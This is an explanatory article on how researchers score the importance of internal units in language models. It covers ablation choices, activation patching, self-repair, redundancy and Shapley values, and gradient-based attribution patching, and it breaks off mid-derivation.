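# Feature importance in language models: how internal units are scored and whether the ranking is stable

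## What is being ranked: model parts, learned features and scores

In research on language models, feature importance is a number that measures how much one internal part of a model matters to the model's output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the computation inside trained neural networks, calculate this number for thousands or millions of parts, then study the highest-ranked ones. In an older use of the phrase in machine learning, feature importance measures how much an input, such as a column in a table or a word in a prompt, drove a prediction. Ranking internal parts is a different problem, partly because researchers first have to decide what counts as a part. The ranking is worth studying only if a second, equally reasonable way of computing it gives roughly the same order.

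### The parts that the architecture fixes

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It turns each input token into a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network of the ordinary kind). Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If one leaves out the normalisation steps, as Zhao (2026) does in *From Approximation to Emergence*, one layer is

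$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t)),$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head takes information from the stream at one token position and adds its own output to the stream at another. The MLP block works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function and scales a fixed output vector by the result.

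Each head, MLP block and neuron adds its output to the residual stream, so one can ask how the model's output would change if that contribution were different. Heads and whole MLP blocks are called components, and they are few enough to rank exhaustively. Neurons are far more numerous, since an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have fed the stream as it has dimensions.

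### Superposition, or why single neurons are hard to read

It is often unclear what a highly ranked neuron responds to, which makes its rank less useful. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Zhao gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

The leading explanation comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but for a number exponential in $n$ of directions that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions, at the price of some interference, and this is superposition. Zhao writes the interference out. If $h$ is the stored vector, $w_i$ the unit-length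 direction of concept $i$ and $x_i$ its strength, then projecting $h$ onto $w_i$ gives

$$h \cdot w_i = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i) .$$

The sum is cross-talk from the other concepts. If concepts are sparse, meaning few are present at any one time, most of its terms are zero and there is little cross-talk.

In the toy experiment, a network had to compress five synthetic concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, it kept the two weighted most heavily in the loss, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The networks were tiny and the data artificial, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. But if something similar happens in a language model, a single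 neuron's axis overlaps with many concept directions, so a high score for the neuron doesn't show which of those concepts is responsible.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual remedy is to rank learned directions in place of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model, an activation being the vector that the model computes at one place for one token. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the general form as an encoder and a decoder:

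$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $f(x)$ a much longer vector, nearly all zeros. Column $d_i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a learned direction. Together with its activation $f_i(x)$ it makes up one feature, and all the features of one trained SAE make up its dictionary. Written out, the activation is a short sum of features plus whatever the SAE fails to capture, the reconstruction error $\varepsilon(x)$:

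$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \varepsilon(x) .$$

Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus, in most versions, a penalty on using many features at once. The two aims conflict, since a sum with fewer terms usually fits worse. The activation rule $\sigma$ decides which features are on:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone; the usual penalty is on the sum of the activations.
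- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and the penalty is on the number of active features.

The choice matters when activation size is used to measure importance. The ReLU penalty shrinks activations because it penalizes their size as well as their number. The scale of the activations is also arbitrary, because halving every activation and doubling every decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out. Researchers commonly fix the scale by giving the columns unit length. Without some such convention, an activation of 3 has no definite meaning.

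The error term is not negligible either. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as activation dimensions on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and the error still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. The paper scores this error as one more unit alongside the features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A ranking of features alone omits whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Researchers also disagree about whether the learned directions are the variables the model uses or only one convenient way of dividing up the activation.

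### From a metric to a score

A unit is important only relative to some model behavior, so an importance score needs a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. Marks and colleagues use subject-verb agreement. A model should prefer "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers", so their metric is $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. For text in general, the metric can be the next-token loss.

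The importance score of a unit $u$ on one prompt $x$, written $s_u(x)$, is then how far the metric moves when one changes that unit, for instance by deleting its activation or swapping in the activation from a contrasting prompt, or else an estimate of that movement from a gradient. Over a dataset $D$ of prompts the score is the average,

$$S_u = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} s_u(x) .$$

A unit's rank can depend on how its effects are averaged over prompts. A unit that raises the metric by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half averages zero, although it matters on every prompt. Averaging absolute values instead gives it a score of 2. A unit with an effect of 5 on one prompt in a thousand and none on the rest averages 0.005, far below a unit that contributes 0.1 on every prompt. The treatment of token positions also varies. Marks and colleagues average each position separately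 when all prompts follow one template, but sum a unit's effects over positions before averaging when the prompts are free text. They then keep the units whose scores are large in absolute value, since a unit that strongly works against the right answer is also part of the explanation.

### Three meanings of "important"

Most rankings of internal units are meant to measure importance in the sense just defined, causal effect on the output. The literature also uses "importance" for two other quantities.

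One is a weight in the training loss. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues give every concept $i$ an importance $I_i$ and train the network to minimise

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2 ,$$

where $x_i'$ is the recovered value. They set these weights by hand, for example $I_i = 0.7^i$. Importance in this sense belongs to the task, and it comes before the network: together with sparsity it determines whether a concept gets a dimension to itself, shares one, or drops out. The real-world counterpart would be how much knowing the concept could lower the loss, as a detector for floppy ears helps a classifier of dog breeds. A trained language model has no list of such weights to look up.

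The other quantity is activity, or the closely related decodability. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature's coefficient as its "activation magnitude, or importance", and measures in a separate experiment how much removing features hurts next-token prediction. A property is decodable if researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict it from the activations.

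A probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use what the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives several reasons. The probe may have detected something correlated with the target, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Later layers may never use the property. A probe with enough capacity can also fit noise. Researchers can test whether the model uses a property by intervening on the model. Elazar and colleagues removed the directions a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed, as described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026).

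*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how far the two senses can differ. It decomposed a probe for true and false statements on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and separately by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them, as measured by a gradient. The two lists overlapped by about 12%, with a rank correlation of 0.10. When the researchers ablated equal numbers of features, those on both lists flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that only the probe favoured and 1% for random ones. This is one probe on one model, but the ablation is a direct check and the gap is large.

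Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found the same split without using a probe. Their input score measures whether the tokens that activate a feature are also the tokens its direction promotes, and their output score measures whether amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt raises the probability of those tokens. They sampled 100 features per layer from two sizes of Gemma 2, and features rarely scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Another in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, those in the last third mostly had high output scores, and those in the middle were low on both. A list sorted by activity would therefore draw on different layers from a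 list sorted by effect on the output.

### Comparing two rankings

A ranking is the list of units sorted by score. The standard measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ units without ties, with $d_u$ the difference between the two places of unit $u$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_u d_u^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Top-k overlap counts how many of the $k$ highest units two rankings have in common. Take five units scored in two runs:

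| Unit | Score, run 1 | Score, run 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 1 |

Units A and B each move by one place, so $\sum d_u^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The correlation is high even though the top unit differs. The top-1 overlap is therefore zero, but the top-2 overlap is complete.

The gap widens with longer lists. If the first ten of 1,000 units trade places with the next ten, the rank correlation is still 0.99999, because the other 980 units have not moved, but the top-10 overlap is zero. The correlation can also fall while the few important units keep their places, because most units in a large dictionary have almost no effect on a given task and noise can shuffle their near-zero scores. A rank correlation reported alone therefore gives little information about the top of a list.

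### What people do with the top of the list

A dictionary of 16 million features is too large for anyone to read through, so researchers use rankings to decide which features to work with. One use is picking features for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to push the model's text towards some concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes the common method, which scores every feature by how differently it activates on two contrasting sets of inputs, keeps the top $k$ and builds the steering vector from those. Its experiments tried values of $k$ from 100 to 1,500. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examines how to choose features before running any intervention. It defines a feature's steerability as the smallest push that produces a fixed change in behaviour, and reports that features with many close neighbours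 in the dictionary needed less of a push, with a rank correlation of up to −0.546. The association is real, but it is only a rough guide for picking individual features.

Choosing features by output score improves steering, but by less than the reported gain suggests. Arad and colleagues dropped features with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, a steering benchmark. On Gemma-2-9B, the result rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They describe the gain as two- to threefold, which fits a comparison with the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had published for SAE steering at those layers. Most of the improvement over the published result at layer 31 was therefore present before filtering.

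Another use is building a circuit, a small subgraph of units that reproduces a behaviour. For verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues recovered most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes, each a feature or an error term, whereas recovering half of it took about 1,500 neurons. They warn that this comparison favours the features, because an error term is a whole vector and carries much more information than one neuron. People also use circuits to edit models. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data where gender predicted the profession. A person then reviewed the features in the classifier's circuit and ablated those related to gender, which raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%.

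In all these cases, researchers set a cutoff and leave the units ranked below it out of the analysis. For one case study, Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep labelling by hand manageable. This left 86 nodes, which accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task. If a slightly different score had ranked another node 80th, that node would have been labelled and included in the diagram.

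## Importance as the measured effect of an intervention

Most scores used to rank units define a unit's importance as how much a metric changes when that unit is altered and the weights and prompt are held fixed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write that removing a component that matters for an input should make the model do worse on that input, and that this "seems like a reasonable definition of importance". However, their own experiments gave them reason to doubt that definition.

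*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the idea of causation used here to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, for whom an event E depends on C if E would happen given C and would not happen without it. For most things, nobody can check the second condition directly, but with a neural network one can rerun the same input with a single number changed. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know the causal structure of a network down to the individual parameter and can read every variable in it, but the variables have no obvious meaning.

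In symbols, the score of unit $u$ on prompt $x$ is

$$s_u(x) = m\bigl(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_u = \tilde a)\bigr) - m(x),$$

where $m$ is the metric, $a_u$ the unit's activation, $\tilde a$ the value that replaces it, and $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ means that the researcher sets the value by hand. A negative score means that the unit was raising the metric. The model recomputes everything downstream of the change, so the score includes whatever later layers do in response, and this is the total effect. One can also hold all other units at their original values, so that the change reaches the output only along the residual stream. That gives the direct effect, which for an attention head is roughly the amount that its own output vector adds to the logit of the token in question.

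### What to put in the unit's place

A transformer has no off switch for a unit, so the researcher has to choose the replacement value. The common choices are:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, this amounts to deleting the component, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out.
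- Mean ablation substitutes the unit's average activation over a dataset, which amounts to swapping the component for a constant.
- Resample ablation copies in the activation that the unit had on another, randomly drawn input.
- Counterfactual ablation copies in the activation from a prompt that matches the original except in the detail under study.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give the same head very different scores. If a head writes the same large vector on every input, zero ablation may severely degrade the output and put the head near the top of the ranking. Mean ablation changes nothing, because the average is the value the head already had. Whether the head counts as important depends on whether importance means the effect of its presence or the information it carries.

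In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage done by replacing a unit's output into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later layers would have used, and spoofing is the insertion of false information. If we copy an attention head's output from a prompt about Susan into a prompt about Mary, the model loses "Mary" but also receives "Susan", or a mixture of signals that never occurred together in training and that later layers handle badly. A score meant to show what the unit contributed should measure only the effect of deletion.

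### Patching in both directions

Counterfactual ablation, also called noising, is one direction of activation patching. In the subject-verb example, one runs the model on "The teachers" and stores the activation of one unit, then runs the model on "The teacher" with the stored activation in place of the unit's own, and measures how far the metric moves towards "are". A large movement shows that the original value was needed.

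Denoising instead starts from the run with the wrong or damaged input and restores a single unit to its value from the clean run. A large effect shows that this unit's value was enough to bring back some of the behaviour with everything else still damaged. Causal tracing, a method for locating factual recall that Li and Janson take from Meng and colleagues, works this way. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", it adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowers the probability of "Paris". It then restores the output of one component or a few neighbouring layers and measures what share of the lost probability returns.

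Need and sufficiency are different properties, and a unit can have either without the other. This matters as soon as units share a job.

### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson's answer to spoofing is to search for the most harmless replacement. They restrict attention to what they call total ablations, in which the replacement value holds no information about the input. Among these they choose the constant

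$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathcal{L}\bigl(M_u(x, a),\, M(x)\bigr),$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M_u(x,a)$ its prediction with unit $u$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss between the two. The unit's importance is the loss that remains at $a^*$. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

They prove that no total ablation gives a smaller gap than the optimal constant. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the unit is fixed at $a$. Zero and mean ablation each evaluate $g$ at one point. Resample ablation draws a random value $A$ independently of the input, so its expected loss is the average of $g(A)$, which cannot be below the minimum of $g$. They argue that any excess over the minimum must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant also carries no information about the input and still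 gives a lower loss.

Their test case was indirect object identification (IOI), a standard task for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". They scored every attention head and MLP block with each method. The counterfactual prompts replaced the names with other random names, and counterfactual mean ablation used the average activation over these prompts.

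| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, the measured damage from zero ablation was about nine times that from optimal ablation. Optimal ablation guarantees a smaller gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that it is the better measurement. The rank correlation is a more independent check, but only to the extent that one trusts counterfactual ablation as the reference. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods at isolating deletion, but it isn't a total ablation because the substitute prompt shares most of its words with the original and can reveal information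 about it.

Results on factual recall support the same conclusion. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson repeated causal tracing with a trained constant in place of the random noise. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% for the best window under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise. The important layers stood out more sharply, which is consistent with spoofing having caused part of the effect measured with noise.

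They also looked for circuits, keeping a set of connections between components and ablating all the others. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the gap under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. So the same small part of a model can seem to explain a behaviour well or badly depending on the values that replace the rest. Optimal ablation requires a separate optimisation for every unit and every task, and the constant it finds is optimal only for the prompts used to find it.

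### Removing a single feature

Ablating a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature takes an extra step because the feature is a direction in an activation vector, and no separate part of the model computes it. Let $h$ be the activation vector where the SAE was trained, since $x$ is the prompt. As before, $d_j$ is the learned direction of feature $j$ and $\varepsilon(h)$ is the reconstruction error.

To ablate feature $j$ on one prompt:

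1. Run the model normally, and record the metric and the vector $h$.
2. Pass $h$ through the SAE's encoder and read off the activation $f_j(h)$.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution: $h' = h - f_j(h)\, d_j$.
4. Put $h'$ back in place of $h$ and let the model compute all later layers from it.
5. Read the metric again. The difference between the two readings is the feature's score.

The subtraction leaves the other features and the reconstruction error $\varepsilon(h)$ unchanged. If feature $j$ is off on this prompt, $h'$ equals $h$ and the score is zero, so no run is necessary. For patching between two prompts, step 3 becomes $h' = h + (\tilde f_j - f_j(h))\, d_j$, where $\tilde f_j$ is the feature's activation on the other prompt. A feature that is off on the original prompt can then have an effect.

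Setting an SAE feature to zero is easier to defend than setting a neuron to zero. For a neuron, zero is arbitrary because the neuron may never take that value. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, argue that zero is an SAE feature's normal value, because training pushes the feature to be off unless it accounts for some way in which $h$ departs from its average.

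Other researchers ablate inside the reconstruction. They replace $h$ by $\hat h = h - \varepsilon(h)$, subtract feature $j$'s contribution from it and run the model on the result. If they then compare the metric with that of the untouched model, the score has two parts:

$$m(\hat h - f_j d_j) - m(h) = \bigl[m(\hat h) - m(h)\bigr] + \bigl[m(\hat h - f_j d_j) - m(\hat h)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the damage from losing the error term. It is the same for every feature of the SAE on a given prompt, so it cannot change a ranking by signed score, but it can easily change a ranking by absolute size. Using $m(\hat h)$ as the baseline removes that bracket. The remaining score can still differ from the one computed with the error term kept, because the later layers are nonlinear and now receive a different input.

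A two-dimensional example shows how much the reconstruction error can change a feature's measured effect. Let $h = (2.1, 1.2)$, with feature 1 contributing $(2, 0)$, feature 2 contributing $(0, 1)$ and an error of $(0.1, 0.2)$. Suppose the rest of the model computes $m = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - 3)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the coordinates of $h$. With the error kept, $m$ is 0.3, and subtracting feature 1 reduces it to 0, so the feature accounts for all of $m$. In the reconstruction $(2, 1)$, which omits the error, $m$ is already 0, so removing the feature changes nothing.

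Marks and colleagues found that removing the error terms on the residual stream of Pythia-70M severely disrupted the model, while removing those on attention and MLP outputs did less harm. A residual-stream feature's score therefore describes a noticeably damaged model if it is computed with the reconstruction in place of the original activations.

### When two units do the same job

Suppose that a model's metric is $y = \max(a, b)$ and that units $a$ and $b$ are both at 1. Setting either unit to zero leaves $y$ at 1, because the other unit is still at 1. Both units therefore get a score of 0, the same as a unit with no connection to the output, although removing them together takes $y$ from 1 to 0. If the metric is instead $y = \min(a, b)$, removing either unit takes $y$ to 0, so each gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2 although $y$ was only 1.

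Mueller calls the max case overdetermination, which means that several causes are present and each would have been enough on its own. Mueller argues that single interventions systematically miss such causes, so averaging over more prompts doesn't help when the redundancy is always present.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, is the standard way to share credit. Let $v(T)$ be the metric when only the units in the set $T$ keep their values and the rest are at zero. With $n$ units in the set $N$, the value of unit $u$ is

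$$\phi_u = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{u\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{u\}) - v(T)\bigr],$$

which is the average amount that $u$ adds when one switches the units on in a random order. For max, $a$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after $b$, so its value is one half. For min, it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which is one half again. Denoising, for its part, reverses the verdicts of ablation:

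| Function, with $a = b = 1$ | Loss from ablating $a$ alone | Loss from ablating both | Gain from restoring $a$ alone, starting at $a = b = 0$ | Shapley value of $a$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\max(a,b)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| $\min(a,b)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The effect on a ranking can be large. If we add a unit $c$, also at 1, that contributes 0.3 to the metric regardless of the other units, single ablation ranks $c$ first for max and last for min. Shapley values rank $a$ and $b$ above $c$ in both cases.

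Shapley values always add up to the total, but they hide the difference between the min case, where removing one unit is enough to disable the behaviour, and the max case, where both must be removed. Running ablation and denoising side by side shows this difference. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, mention work by Chen and colleagues that combines the two directions in this way to recover OR-like paths that standard circuit discovery omits.

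### Compensation in trained models

The max example matters in practice because trained models can also be redundant. McGrath and colleagues found a good deal of redundancy in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, they compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token with the change in that logit when they resample-ablated the layer. They expected ablation to lower the logit by at least as much as the direct effect, since it also deprives later layers of that layer's output, but for most layers and prompts it lowered the logit by less.

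This happened because later layers changed their outputs. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating an attention layer such as layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was gone. At middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cannot explain this because the model was trained without it.

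A uniform 70% discount would shrink all scores and leave the order alone. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that the discount is far from uniform. They ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary pretraining text. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens. Their measure is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

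the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head's direct effect was 0.5 and ablating it costs only 0.2, the rest of the model made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in amounts that varied from head to head and, for the same head, widely from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the original effect, and the model did better without the head.

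Part of this has nothing to do with backup units. Just before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. Deleting a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains gets amplified:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Bigl(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Bigr)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

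If the logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is only 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this normalisation can account for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, a figure they call directional. How often the ratio exceeds 1 also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, it did so on about 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

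Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about how self-repair affects circuit discovery. They argue that importance is heavy-tailed, with a few units far above the rest, so even a large percentage cut in the measured effects won't change which units belong in the circuit, except in borderline cases. They did not test this, but it is a reasonable argument for deciding membership. It gives much less reason to trust the order. A head with an effect of 1.0 before repair scores 0.3 if 70% of that effect is repaired, which ranks it below a head with an unrepaired effect of 0.4.

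Gong and colleagues report a case where single ablation also fails to identify which heads belong to a circuit. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowers the margin between the correct and the competing name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, then contribute more. Removing the name movers and the backups together has an effect 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. Ranking heads by single ablation barely separates the backups from other heads. It places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

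They also prove that this failure extends beyond ablation. No score that uses only a unit's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from a useless unit. A variant of the max example shows why. Let $y = \max(a, b)$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and let $c = 1$ have no connection to $y$. In the intact model, $b$ and $c$ have the same activation, and both have zero gradient and zero ablation effect. When $a$ is removed, $b$ keeps the output at 1, while $c$ still has no effect.

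The proposed remedy ranks each unit by how much its ablation effect grows once a chosen set of primary units is removed. With the three name movers as that set, the 60% rises to 94%. Removing other trios of heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the gain depends on removing the right heads. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. In 11 of 12 further test cases, the growth score agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.12. The method is also narrower than a general ranking, because someone has to choose the primary units first.

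### Backups or counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that the compensating unit was already counteracting the other unit before the ablation, which merely removes what it was counteracting. They dispute the idea, suggested by words like "backup" and "self-repair", that such units become active when something breaks.

They tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model one or two neurons, the core, carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues then varied the core's activation in steps. On their scale a dose of $\lambda = +1$ leaves the core at its own value, $-1$ gives it the value from the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint. A unit that switches on in an emergency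 should stay flat over the first part of this range and then rise. A standing opponent should follow a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is the contribution of downstream unit $r$ to the verdict and $\gamma_r$ is negative for an opponent. They fitted lines at three doses and predicted the contributions at two others, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

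The fit is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least in this setting. But it covers only one task, measured at one token, and the researchers chose the downstream units because their output vectors promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes. That is compatible with the measurements of Gong and colleagues, who found that the backups' direct contribution was already 0.57 before the name movers were removed and rose to 1.68 afterward.

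The dose scale also exposes a problem with comparing ablation scores. Setting a core neuron to the value $v$ delivers the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(\mu - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the neuron's two activations and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus its own. Take a neuron that sits at 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Mean ablation, with a mean of 3, gives a dose of 0 on both and does remove the signal. Zero ablation gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, well past the partner's value, and +3 on the false one, where it strengthens the signal that it was meant to delete. Since the dose depends on the activations of each neuron on each pair, a table of zero-ablation scores compares units that have received different treatments.

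### Causes that act through other units

Mueller also points out that dependence is not always transitive, which causes difficulty even without redundancy. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker sees it and ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it. Likewise, a unit in an early layer can determine what an important later unit does and have no measurable effect on the output.

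Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, in which Marks and colleagues had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. The circuit contained a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it included no inputs to that feature, so it didn't show how the model computed it. Mueller reran the same method with that feature's activation as the metric in place of the output. The new circuit included layer-0 features for particular numbers, layer-1 features for sequences of numbers and layer-2 features for increasing sequences. The explanation needs these features, but the first circuit left them out because their effect on the original metric was too small. Mueller notes that tracing every such dependency soon makes the graph too large to read, and that some of the added features (in this case, features for citations) may reflect the particular prompts more than the behaviour.

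### What the measurements cost

Exact scoring runs the model once for each unit on each prompt, plus one unaltered run per prompt. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so scoring them on 100 prompts takes 14,400 ablated runs, which is easy. A single SAE on Pythia-70M covers one place in a very small model but has 32,768 features, and patching each of them on 100 prompts would take about 3.3 million runs. Skipping inactive features cuts the number of runs considerably, but it still grows with every layer and prompt.

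Accounting for redundancy takes more computation. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and exact Shapley values would require the metric for all $2^{144}$ subsets, about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley averages a neuron's effect over many subsets. Gong and colleagues' conditional ranking needs only two runs per unit and prompt because it considers only one removed set. Marks and colleagues, and Hanna and Mueller, found that even single-feature effects took too much computation to measure exactly for whole dictionaries, so they estimated them from gradients.

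## Importance estimated from gradients

Instead of running a model once per unit, researchers can use gradients to estimate every unit's importance together. A gradient gives the rate at which the metric would change with each activation. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the gradients for all activations in one backward pass. Researchers who use this method hold that one or a few such passes can score every unit well enough to find the important ones. They still define importance as the effect of an intervention, but they estimate that effect from the gradient because doing so takes less computation.

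### Attribution patching

The basic method, attribution patching, comes from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Let $a_u$ be a unit's activation on the original prompt and $\tilde a$ its activation on the contrasting prompt. Write the metric as a function of this one activation, with later layers recomputed as usual:

$$F_u(a) = m\bigl(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_u = a)\bigr).$$

Exact patching measures $F_u(\tilde a) - F_u(a_u)$. A Taylor expansion around the original activation gives

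$$F_u(\tilde a) = F_u(a_u) + (\tilde a - a_u)^\top \nabla F_u(a_u) + \tfrac12 (\tilde a - a_u)^\top H\, (\tilde a - a_u) + \dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps the linear term and drops the rest:

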